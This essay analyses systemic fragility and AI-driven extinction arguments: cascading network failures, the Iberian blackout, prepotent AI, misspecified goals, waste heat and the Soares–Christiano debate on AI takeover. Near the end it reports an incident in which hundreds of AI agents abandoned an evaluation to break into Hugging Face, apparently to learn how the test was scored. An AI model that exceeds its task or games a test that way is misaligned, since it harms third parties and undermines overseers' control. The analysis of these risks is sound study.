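Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and maintenance workers had left the valves on the backup line closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve had closed. They also thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

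None of these faults would have done much harm alone. Perrow argued that in a system with enough hidden connections, small faults will sometimes combine in ways that its designers didn't imagine and its operators can't work out in time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, and nobody can pause the process or swap one part for another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can predict how it might fail. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that serious accidents there were bound to happen occasionally. Extra safety devices help less than one would hope because each adds another part that can interact with the rest.

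In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, did more hopeful research on highly reliable organizations. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and an electricity company. The staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

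The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear on a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

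Neither side can settle the matter from its own cases. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has never failed may not have run for long enough. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so their work doesn't show how many others used the same methods and failed anyway. Their evidence seems less relevant than Perrow's to the supply of a city, because an aircraft carrier has one captain, one purpose and a generous budget, while nobody is in charge of the combined system of grids, banks, ports and farms. Hardly anyone practises for the failure of that system.

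### When two networks depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) calculates how much damage an idealized system can take before all of it fails, which Perrow did not do. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2010. The paper's networks consist of points, called nodes, joined by randomly placed links. A node works only if it belongs to the giant cluster, a single connected group containing a sizeable share of all the nodes.

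Suppose that an accident destroys nodes at random and leaves a share p of them intact. Let k be the average number of links per node before the accident, and P the share of the original nodes that still work. An intact node is cut off if none of its links leads to the giant cluster, which has a probability of exp(−k × P). So:

P = p × (1 − exp(−k × P))

This is the epidemic equation with an extra factor of p. It has a solution above zero only if p × k is greater than 1. A single network with four links per node therefore fails completely when only 25 per cent of its nodes remain.

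Now give every node a partner in a second network. The partners might be a power station and the computer that controls it, each of which needs the other. Both work only if each belongs to the giant cluster of its own network, so the condition applies twice:

P = p × (1 − exp(−k × P))²

Buldyrev and colleagues found that the threshold is now 2.4554 ÷ k. With four links per node, the pair collapses when about 61 per cent of nodes remain, after a loss of 39 per cent instead of 75. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these results:

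| Nodes left by the accident | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 9% | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the pair drops from 37 per cent working to nothing when the accident destroys one more node in every hundred. When a node fails in one network, its partner in the other fails too. This cuts off more nodes in the second network, and their partners in the first then fail. The failures stop by themselves if the share of nodes that survive the accident is just above the threshold, but continue until nothing works if it is just below.

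Hubs, which are nodes with many links, normally help a network survive random damage. They help less when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a node in the other that has few links and is easily cut off. An engineer who tested each network separately could therefore think the pair much safer than it is.

The model has no repair crews, fuel tanks or spare parts, and it ignores distance and the way current shifts onto other lines when one fails. It also makes every node depend on exactly one partner, whereas real control centres often have generators. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, review later work in which only some nodes needed a partner. The collapse was still sudden when 80 per cent of nodes did, but when only 10 per cent did, it was gradual, as in a single network.

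Havlin and colleagues illustrate the theory with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003. However, the cascade on their map is a simulation that assumes each communication server depended on the nearest power station. European grid operators traced the real blackout to lines from Switzerland that failed one after another after the first touched a tree. The model is a good argument for backup power at control centres, but the 61 per cent figure is not an estimate for any actual grid. The model also counts every node outside the giant cluster as failed, so a village with its own well and fields would count as failed even though its people might be fine.

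### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that an accumulation of harmless inventions could be as destructive as Bostrom's black ball, a single disastrous invention. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

He first notes that small chances of failure add up when a system needs all of its parts. If each part independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system that needs 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance of failing. An old family farm needed little more than a blacksmith and draft animals, and the family could borrow from neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and software on distant servers.

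If each of the 100 parts has an equally reliable and independent spare, the chance of failure drops from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. Manheim's case therefore depends less on complexity than on whether people will pay for spares and whether the spares will fail at the same time as the originals.

He thinks companies will spend too little on safety. A company that goes bankrupt loses only its own value, however much damage its failure does to others, so it has no reason to buy as much safety as everyone else would like. Companies also share suppliers without knowing it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut.

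For fragility to end in collapse, Manheim says, three further conditions must hold:

- People cannot go back to simpler systems, because the old equipment and skills have gone.
- Failures are rare enough that people build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace before one fails.
- Failures either set each other off like dominoes or have a common cause.

The second condition is the least obvious. Frequent small failures are a nuisance, but they reveal weaknesses while people can still fix them. A moderate investment in safety may prevent the small failures but not the large ones.

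Manheim says his hypothesis would fail if new technologies in every critical system started to favour robustness, if society became so rich that robustness cost almost nothing, or if weaknesses became easy to find in advance. He thinks the present risk is probably "not yet critical". His conclusion sounds stronger than it is, because over an indefinite future even a small constant risk makes collapse almost certain. He gives no estimate of how fast fragility is rising, which we would need to judge whether to worry about this century.

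Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, distinguish between the hazard that starts a catastrophe, the vulnerability of the system it strikes, and the amplification that makes the damage larger than the initial harm. They argue that vulnerability is growing because the world is more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no individual fully understands. They compare interconnection to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

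People's reactions can also worsen a shortage. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that governments usually push food prices higher when they respond to a price jump by restricting exports. In 2007 and 2008, the world price of rice roughly tripled after India, Vietnam and others limited exports, although there had been no major failure of the rice harvest.

Their fourth category, latent risk, covers dangers that are dormant now but would become active after a collapse. For example, survivors might be unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the most accessible coal and oil. This possibility makes recovery less certain, though ruined cities would contain plenty of metal. Arnscheidt and colleagues classify risks but do not calculate their probabilities.

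### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The voltage in a power line has to stay within set limits, and that day it rose too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the collapse second by second. Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later, for a total of about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

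To avoid damage, generators disconnect when the voltage is too high. But many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and triggered others. Spain's grid had little room for error because its upper operating limit was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that absorbs excess voltage, and only about 58 per cent of its capacity was in use at 12:32. The automatic defences responded to a shortage of power by cutting off customers, and this could not stop the voltage from rising.

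The investigators found no single root cause. One contributing factor was that operators had calmed unwanted oscillations in the grid earlier that day, using measures that also raised the voltage. This is a strong example of the kind of accident Perrow described. However, disconnecting the peninsula contained the failure. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* states that the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of France near the border, had no significant disturbance.

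Most power stations need an outside supply of electricity to start up. Portugal had two that could start without one, and ENTSO-E (2025) reports that, after failed attempts at both, one started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. Portugal's transmission grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that 99.95 per cent of demand had been restored by 7:00. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, by the EU's energy regulation agency ACER, says that hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco helped the recovery.

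### The CrowdStrike outage

The outage of 19 July 2024 spread through shared software, not from one failing machine to the next. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The Independent describes a mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the program then tried to use memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed.

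TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines and hospitals, so the disruption was far greater than the percentage suggests. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time because a machine that keeps crashing cannot download a correction. About 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online again within a week, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports about 99 per cent by 29 July.

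The update was a common cause in Manheim's sense, and its effects crossed borders and oceans that would have stopped the Iberian blackout. It had also passed the company's checks, so the failure didn't require malice or even unusual carelessness.

### What would make repair fail

Both recoveries were quick compared with the times in the first table. Spain and Portugal had power again before most hospitals would have run out of diesel, and long before the shops would have been empty. Other large failures may last longer. In these two cases, the equipment was mostly undamaged, neighbouring infrastructure was working, and repair crews still had food, fuel and some means of communication. If any of these had been missing, repair would have taken longer.

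Damage to large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines, would be the most serious obstacle. Moersdorf and colleagues report that manufacturers need 12 to 24 months to make one, often to a custom design, whereas world grain stocks would last about four months. A region that lost many transformers would therefore need outside help to feed itself until replacements arrived. If every region lost them at once, none could help the others, and the transformer factories would have no power either.

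It is much harder to see how an accident could do this everywhere. Of the four causes that Moersdorf and colleagues list, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and coordinated cyber-attacks are deliberate. The third, an extreme pandemic, could start with a laboratory accident and keep essential workers at home, but it would have to be far deadlier than COVID-19. The fourth, a solar storm, is a natural hazard.

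Experts disagree about how much a solar storm would destroy. Moersdorf and colleagues fear permanent damage to transformers and outages lasting years. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for grids, judged voltage collapse more likely than widespread loss of transformers. A storm in 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. If the corporation is right, a severe storm might cause a blackout like the Iberian one, but larger. Equipment that disconnects to protect itself helps a blackout spread, but it also survives, so engineers can restart it.

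A software error could reach many grids at once, as CrowdStrike's update reached many companies. It would usually leave the machinery intact, but it could cause physical damage. In a 2007 test, American engineers wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands that connected it to the grid out of step. An accident could do this worldwide only if grids shared the same faulty software and lacked separate physical protection. Grids currently use varied equipment from different decades, which makes such an accident less likely.

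### People who depend least on the network

If repairs failed across the world for a year or more, billions of people could die, even though the air, climate and soil had hardly changed. No other mechanism could do so much harm with so small a physical disturbance. This makes the fragility of supply systems a strong reason to fear a global catastrophe.

Failures that spread through power, food and trade are a much weaker reason to expect extinction than to expect many deaths, because people lose only what these networks supplied to them. Someone on the thirtieth floor of a tower depends on the networks for water, food, heat and medicine. A family that grows millet by hand and draws water from a well may depend on them for tools, salt, medicine and perhaps some fertilizer. Losing those would shorten lives and make bad harvests deadlier, but most such families would not die within the year.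 Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that yield losses would be smallest in most of Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs.

Manheim (2018) accepted much of this in an early draft of *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, finding it implausible that no self-sufficient group would survive even a near-complete collapse of food supplies. But he added that a gradual collapse would give hungry people time to find such groups and take what they had. That is a serious danger for villages near cities or main roads, but less so for islands and remote highlands, since raiders would need food and fuel to get there and their numbers would fall as the shortage continued.

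A long blackout could also cause nuclear accidents. Nuclear power stations need electricity to cool their fuel, and three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power. Many such accidents at once would poison large areas, but probably not every place where people can farm. A cascade would kill the people least dependent on industry only if it triggered something that reached them directly, such as a nuclear war that darkened the sky.

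## AI systems that change the Earth as a side effect

A family that grows its own food and draws its own water could survive a long blackout, but not the loss of its fields or a rise in temperature that made outdoor work fatal. AI systems that ran mines, factories and power stations all over the world could cause either one, even if nobody had given them a harmful goal. Critch and Krueger had such systems in mind when they wrote the Human Fragility Argument. Nobody has built one, so the case has to rest on theory, physics and comparisons with what people have done to other species.

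### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

Critch and Krueger define three categories of AI, each a subset of the one before. Transformative AI, a term they take from the funding organization Open Philanthropy, changes the world at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Prepotent AI is transformative AI whose effects no group of people could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI that creates conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

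People might still be able to undo what a transformative system had done. They could not stop a prepotent system from transforming the Earth, but they might be able to influence how it did so. Once an unsurvivable system was at work, people could not prevent extinction.

A system can also move into a more dangerous category after people have started using it. In one example, a group releases a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and a second group independently publishes an algorithm that provides that ability. The system finds and uses the algorithm and becomes prepotent, though neither group intended this or is solely responsible.

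An AI system could be prepotent without being better than people at everything. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough: outperforming the world's scientists and engineers, persuading nations to hand over their resources, or copying itself and using up physical resources faster than people could intervene. They compare the last to a virus, which can kill a much larger organism by taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The host's death is a side effect of this copying, and the virus can cause it without being cleverer than the host, as long as it gets past the immune system.

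### What machines need

People who damage their surroundings usually suffer for it themselves. Londoners who burned coal also breathed the smoke, and after the smog of 1952 killed thousands of them, Parliament restricted coal fires. This check is slow and unreliable, but it has helped keep the air breathable.

An AI system made of machines would not need to breathe or eat, and oxygen and damp air would corrode its metal parts. Manufacturers already sell electronic components that work at 125 °C. The system could therefore keep its equipment working while the air, soil and temperature became fatal to people. It would preserve the conditions for human survival only if its goals included them, if people made it do so, or if it still needed people.

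The needs of machines and people overlap a little, but not enough to protect people. Computers have to get rid of heat, which is harder in hot surroundings, and chip factories use a lot of very clean water. But cooling a data centre when the air outside is at 55 °C would be expensive but possible, whereas a farmer could not work in that heat at all.

### Goals that leave something out

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody would buy, before he discovered that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The program would have followed its instructions, which did not account for demand.

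In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of story. They describe the world as a list of features, such as clean water or free time, and assume that people always prefer more of each. Because resources are limited, at some point more of one feature means less of another. A designer gives a machine a goal that rewards only some of the features, and the machine keeps raising its score as far as it can.

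They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the goal does mention, and get a higher score. The state would therefore not be final.

For example, people in a region might have 100 square kilometres of land to use for factories and farms. They value each only if they have some of the other, so their satisfaction can be scored by multiplying the two areas. They give an AI system the goal of increasing the land used for factories, without mentioning farms.

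| Factories (km²) | Farms (km²) | Value to people (factories × farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

People gain until the factories cover half the land, so the goal would look good to anyone who judged it by its early results. At 90 square kilometres people are back where they started, and after that they lose nearly everything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. The model had four features: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. Total value ended up below its starting level whichever two of these they put into the goal.

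They point out that an omitted feature at its lowest level need not be a disaster, because that level might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit, whatever the method of optimization. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low.

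The theorem supports the fragility argument only where its assumptions fit. The machine must compete with people for the resources they need. Factories compete with farms for land but hardly compete with people for oxygen, so a system could expand a great deal without using much oxygen. The machine's goal must also be one that can never be fully achieved. A system that has to make 1,000 bottles and then stop will not keep building bottle factories. The theorem also has no time scale, so "eventually" could mean a decade or a million years.

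The risk of extinction also depends on which features the designer leaves out of the AI's goal. People need far fewer things to survive than they care about, and a designer worried about extinction could include breathable air, moderate temperatures and enough farmland in the goal. People might then survive in a world that had lost most of what they valued. The designer's list could still be incomplete, just as chemists' understanding was when they thought CFCs were harmless.

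Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine can leave unchanged every feature omitted from its goal, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Or people can keep revising the goal as they see the results, provided the machine neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than they can react. The definition of prepotent AI does not rule out the second remedy, since people might still influence such a system. But a system that transformed the Earth within a few years would leave people little time to notice mistakes.

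A goal can also go wrong even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate stage, with a true reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. If the designer mistakenly gives even a little credit for the intermediate stage, the agent can score best by staying there forever. People make this mistake when they first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for its own sake. A company's software might treat output as an end in itself in the same way.

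### Heat from power stations

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe one way such a system might kill people. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, an AI called Sable develops fusion reactors and keeps building more to pursue its own goals. The Earth becomes too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans, used as coolant, boil away.

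Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), which is only 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Climate scientists' middle estimates imply that the planet warms by about 1 °C for every extra 1.2 watts per square metre. Warming it by 10 °C would therefore take 12 watts per square metre, over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

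12 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵ W = 6,100 TW

6,100 ÷ 20 ≈ 306

So power use would have to rise about 300-fold. At 2.3 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which energy use has grown in modern times, that would take ln(306) ÷ ln(1.023), or about 250 years. If power use doubled every year, it would take a little over eight years.

| Extra heat (W/m²) | Eventual warming | Power needed | Time at 2.3% growth | Time at yearly doubling |
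|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 °C | 610 TW | 150 years | 4.9 years |
| 3.6 | 3 °C | 1,800 TW | 199 years | 6.5 years |
| 12 | 10 °C | 6,100 TW | 252 years | 8.3 years |
| 24 | 20 °C | 12,000 TW | 282 years | 9.3 years |
| 60 | Oceans start to evaporate uncontrollably | 31,000 TW | 322 years | 10.6 years |

The rule of 1.2 watts per degree becomes unreliable well before 20 °C, so the last row instead uses the most heat that an atmosphere full of water vapour can send back into space, about 300 watts per square metre. The Earth already absorbs about 240 from the Sun, which leaves about 60. This figure is rough because published estimates of the limit vary.

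Sherwood and Huber estimate that ten degrees of warming would probably not kill everyone directly. Twenty degrees might leave only polar regions and high mountains habitable. If power use doubled every year, it would take only one year to grow from the level that causes ten degrees of warming to the level that causes twenty. Heating and evaporating all the water in the oceans takes about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which 31,000 TW would supply in about 4,000 years. People would have died long before the oceans evaporated.

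Warming from waste heat is much easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide. Waste heat escapes into space almost as fast as machines produce it, so if the power stations stopped, most of the warming at the surface would fade over years or decades. People would have about a century between the first degree of warming and the tenth if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, but little more than three years if it doubled every year, though the oceans would delay some of the warming. The heat could therefore kill everyone only if people were unable to switch the machines off. A prepotent system could make the Earth unlivable in this way, but that possibility does not make such a system any more likely to exist.

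Doubling every year would also be hard. In the first year, the system would have to build as much generating capacity as people have built so far, along with the mines and factories to supply it. Machines that could make more machines without human help might manage that, since some living things double far faster, but nobody has yet built an industry that can copy itself.

Solar panels would mostly avoid the heat problem, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. At an average of 20 watts per square metre, supplying 1,000 TW, or 50 times today's power use, would take 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's farmland and pasture. If power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than six years. An AI system could start with deserts and the open sea, but if it never stopped growing, farms could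 disappear before the heat became fatal.

### Firms that nobody can stop

Sable is a single system with its own goals. Critch's 2021 *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how many ordinary companies could produce a similar result. Software firms start selling tools that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use them make decisions faster, so those that refuse fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

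For a long time people benefit. Goods become very cheap, so a court would find it hard to see any harm to consumers. Regulators cannot follow what the firms are doing, and board members cannot tell whether their own companies still serve human interests. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are too well defended, and too essential to people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The firms then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

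Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate too, and regulators demand more detailed reports. But countries with loose rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules. All three versions end the same way, because the fastest producers outcompete the rest. Critch concludes that making one AI system safe or shutting down one company might not be enough, and that people may have to reduce the competitive pressure itself. The story is an example of Bostrom's type 2b, with automated firms in place of drivers and power companies.

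Farmland and fresh water are more vulnerable than oxygen. Firms could plausibly build over farmland, and they could pollute rivers or divert them for cooling, although a society with cheap energy could desalinate seawater. The air holds so much oxygen that even if the firms destroyed every plant, people would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen.

A bigger gap in the story is why nobody objects earlier. If a company's software did what its owners wanted, hungry owners would tell it to grow food. One answer is that careful supervision takes time, so each board lets its software make more decisions alone to keep up with rivals, though all the boards would prefer to slow down together. That seems plausible for small losses of control, since companies already cut corners under pressure. It is harder to believe of the last stages, when food prices would be soaring and farming would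 be one of the most profitable businesses. The owners would have to lose all real control before then, and the story does not explain in detail how that happens.

### What people have done to other species

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports an analogy from the book. Most people would like orangutans to thrive, but people destroy the forests orangutans live in because they want the land. A powerful AI system might treat people the same way. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

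Between 1 and 2 per cent of known mammal and bird species have died out since 1500. Conservationists class about a quarter of the surviving mammal species as threatened, so the final toll could be much higher. Earlier, between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about two-thirds of the genera of large land mammals disappeared as people spread around the world. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate.

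The causes differ too. Many extinct birds lived on islands, where rats and cats that arrived by ship ate them or their eggs. Hunters killed off other species for meat, skins or feathers. Farming and logging are now the greatest threats to most land animals. Habitat loss is the closest match to the AI scenario, and so far it has more often reduced species to small remnants than eliminated them. Orangutans survive, and hunters as well as loggers have caused their decline.

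A species can die out even if it is numerous. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. Hunters shipped them to city markets by rail while settlers cleared the forests where they nested, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Nobody had wanted the species to die out. The comparison with humans is imperfect, because the pigeons bred in huge colonies and may have failed to breed once their numbers fell, whereas people can raise children in small groups.

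People also have several advantages over orangutans. They live on every continent, can work out what is harming them, and can move, negotiate or fight back. Most importantly, people will build the AI systems and have at least some influence over the systems' goals, whereas orangutans had no influence over human goals.

In another respect, the analogy is too reassuring. Other mammals need roughly the same air, water and temperatures as people, so people who protect these things for themselves also protect them for other mammals. Machines would not need them. Some animals have also survived because people like them or passed laws to protect them, and an AI system might have no similar concern for us. The analogy shows that indifference can be fatal, but the actual losses do not support the claim that it usually is.

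### Whether AI would still need people

An AI system that accidentally killed everyone today would stop working within days. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, which come from the networks whose failure the previous section described.

This dependence could end. An online supplement to the book, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down. It cites chess, where a person working with a computer now plays worse than the computer alone, and medicine, where doctors often do worse with an AI's help than the AI does by itself. These are narrow tasks, and neither involves physical work such as repairing a power line. But the competing firms in Critch's story would have good commercial reasons to automate physical work too. The need for people therefore protects them only until robots can maintain the whole supply chain, and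 nobody can say confidently when that will be.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that people could still trade with AI systems. According to the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replies that this law did not prevent horses from being sent to the glue factory once people had cars. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960.

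Under the law of comparative advantage, trade makes people better off than they would be without it, but this may not be enough to live on. Suppose that automated firms would pay 10 dollars a day for a person's work, while the land needed to feed that person could earn 50 dollars a day under solar panels. Both sides would still gain from the work, but the worker could not afford to eat.

People who owned the land would be fine as long as the machines respected their ownership. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another supplement to the book, argues that they probably would not. AI systems could make agreements with each other and leave people out, much as farmers do not consider another farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The AI systems might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting their programming, which people could not do. The supplement compares human ownership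 of the Earth to a city where mice legally own most of the property and people have to obey them, an arrangement that would not last.

The mouse comparison assumes that AI would exceed people in ability by as much as people exceed mice. It is less convincing for AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people and still depend on human courts, land and labour. People might then use existing laws to keep their property and slow the systems' expansion.

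### What it would cost to spare humanity

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a truly indifferent superintelligence would have several reasons to destroy humanity. Living things contain energy it could use. Building structures around the Sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. He adds that horses survive mostly because some people are fond of them.

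The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares had not considered how little an AI would gain by killing humanity. He guessed that doing so would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. Many people would pay far more than a trillionth of their wealth to protect an animal they will never see, so even a very slight concern for humanity could be enough for an AI to spare it.

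The Sun's output supports his figures, since the Earth receives less than one two-billionth of its light. A system that could collect all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. But this applies only to a system that can expand into space. A system confined to the Earth would have to stop at about 600 TW instead of 6,100 if it spared humanity by limiting its waste heat to 1 °C of warming. It would give up 90 per cent of the power it could otherwise use, at least until it could move its power stations off the planet.

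A delay is also more damaging in a race. Christiano thought an AI was most likely to kill humanity during a conflict with other AI systems, when a few days' lead could decide who controlled the resources. He found it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that an AI would block out the Sun. His view is therefore not very reassuring about the competing-firms scenario, where every firm is in a race.

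Soares and Christiano disagree most about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Soares thinks that making it do so would be almost as hard as giving it good goals in general. He accepts that it might care a little about something resembling human beings, but he expects it to replace us with a version it liked better. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it, and that Soares is far too confident about how such minds would work. Christiano seems right about Soares's overconfidence, because nobody has observed a mind of this kind and a very slight preference in either direction could decide the outcome.

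Neither of them treats human survival as the usual result of an AI takeover. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Another participant in the discussion first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these give a one in three chance of extinction. The participant later called both mass death and extinction notably less likely. All these figures are guesses, and they assume that an AI has already gained control.

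### Other ways humanity might survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists four ways people could avoid destruction by AI. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough. Governments might ban the dangerous research. Powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them.

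AI can destroy humanity only if all four fail. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that they all did would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, the result would be about 66 per cent. As with the list of survival conditions, the result depends almost entirely on the individual estimates and on whether the failures are correlated. They probably are to some extent, because competition between companies or countries makes a ban less likely and also weakens supervision.

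The Human Fragility Argument concerns systems that nobody has tried to make safe, but someone usually does try. Any of these four outcomes could prevent extinction, even if most conceivable systems would be deadly. Scientific obstacles seem the least dependable of the four, since AI has improved quickly for years. People have more influence over the other three.

Events in 2026 have tested the last one, detecting and disabling dangerous systems. In July, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can cause harm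 nobody requested, in large numbers and in pursuit of a trivial goal. It also exposed weak supervision, since OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only about a week after it ended, according to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). But the agents had no control over farms, water or the climate, and people contained them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward extinction does not automatically support the rest. An agent that leaves its assigned task makes step 3 of the fragility argument somewhat easier to believe, but it is no evidence that AI systems could soon run the world's industry without people.

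## Whether anyone would survive a global catastrophe

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 820,000 people alive, as Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A very high death toll is therefore not enough to establish step 4 of the fragility argument, the claim that no group of people would survive and be able to recover.

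### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

Each nine added to the death rate, as in going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the number of survivors by ten. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a death rate of 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,200 alive. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, a disaster would have to give each person about a 99.99999999 per cent chance of dying.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone is equally likely to die, which makes extinction look easier than it is. Suppose that a disaster kills 99.99 per cent of people in regular contact with the rest of the world, but only 10 per cent of 8 million people in remote places. About 800,000 of the first group survive, along with 7.2 million of the second. Nine in ten survivors are from remote places, and most of them would survive a second disaster of the same kind.

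Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, list the ways a catastrophe could reach everyone. It might be everywhere, like a poison spread through the atmosphere. People might carry it with them, like an infection. Someone might hunt down the survivors. Or the environment might change so much that it could no longer support human life. A collapse might also kill only some people at first but take away an ability the rest need in the long run, such as the ability to adapt to new conditions.

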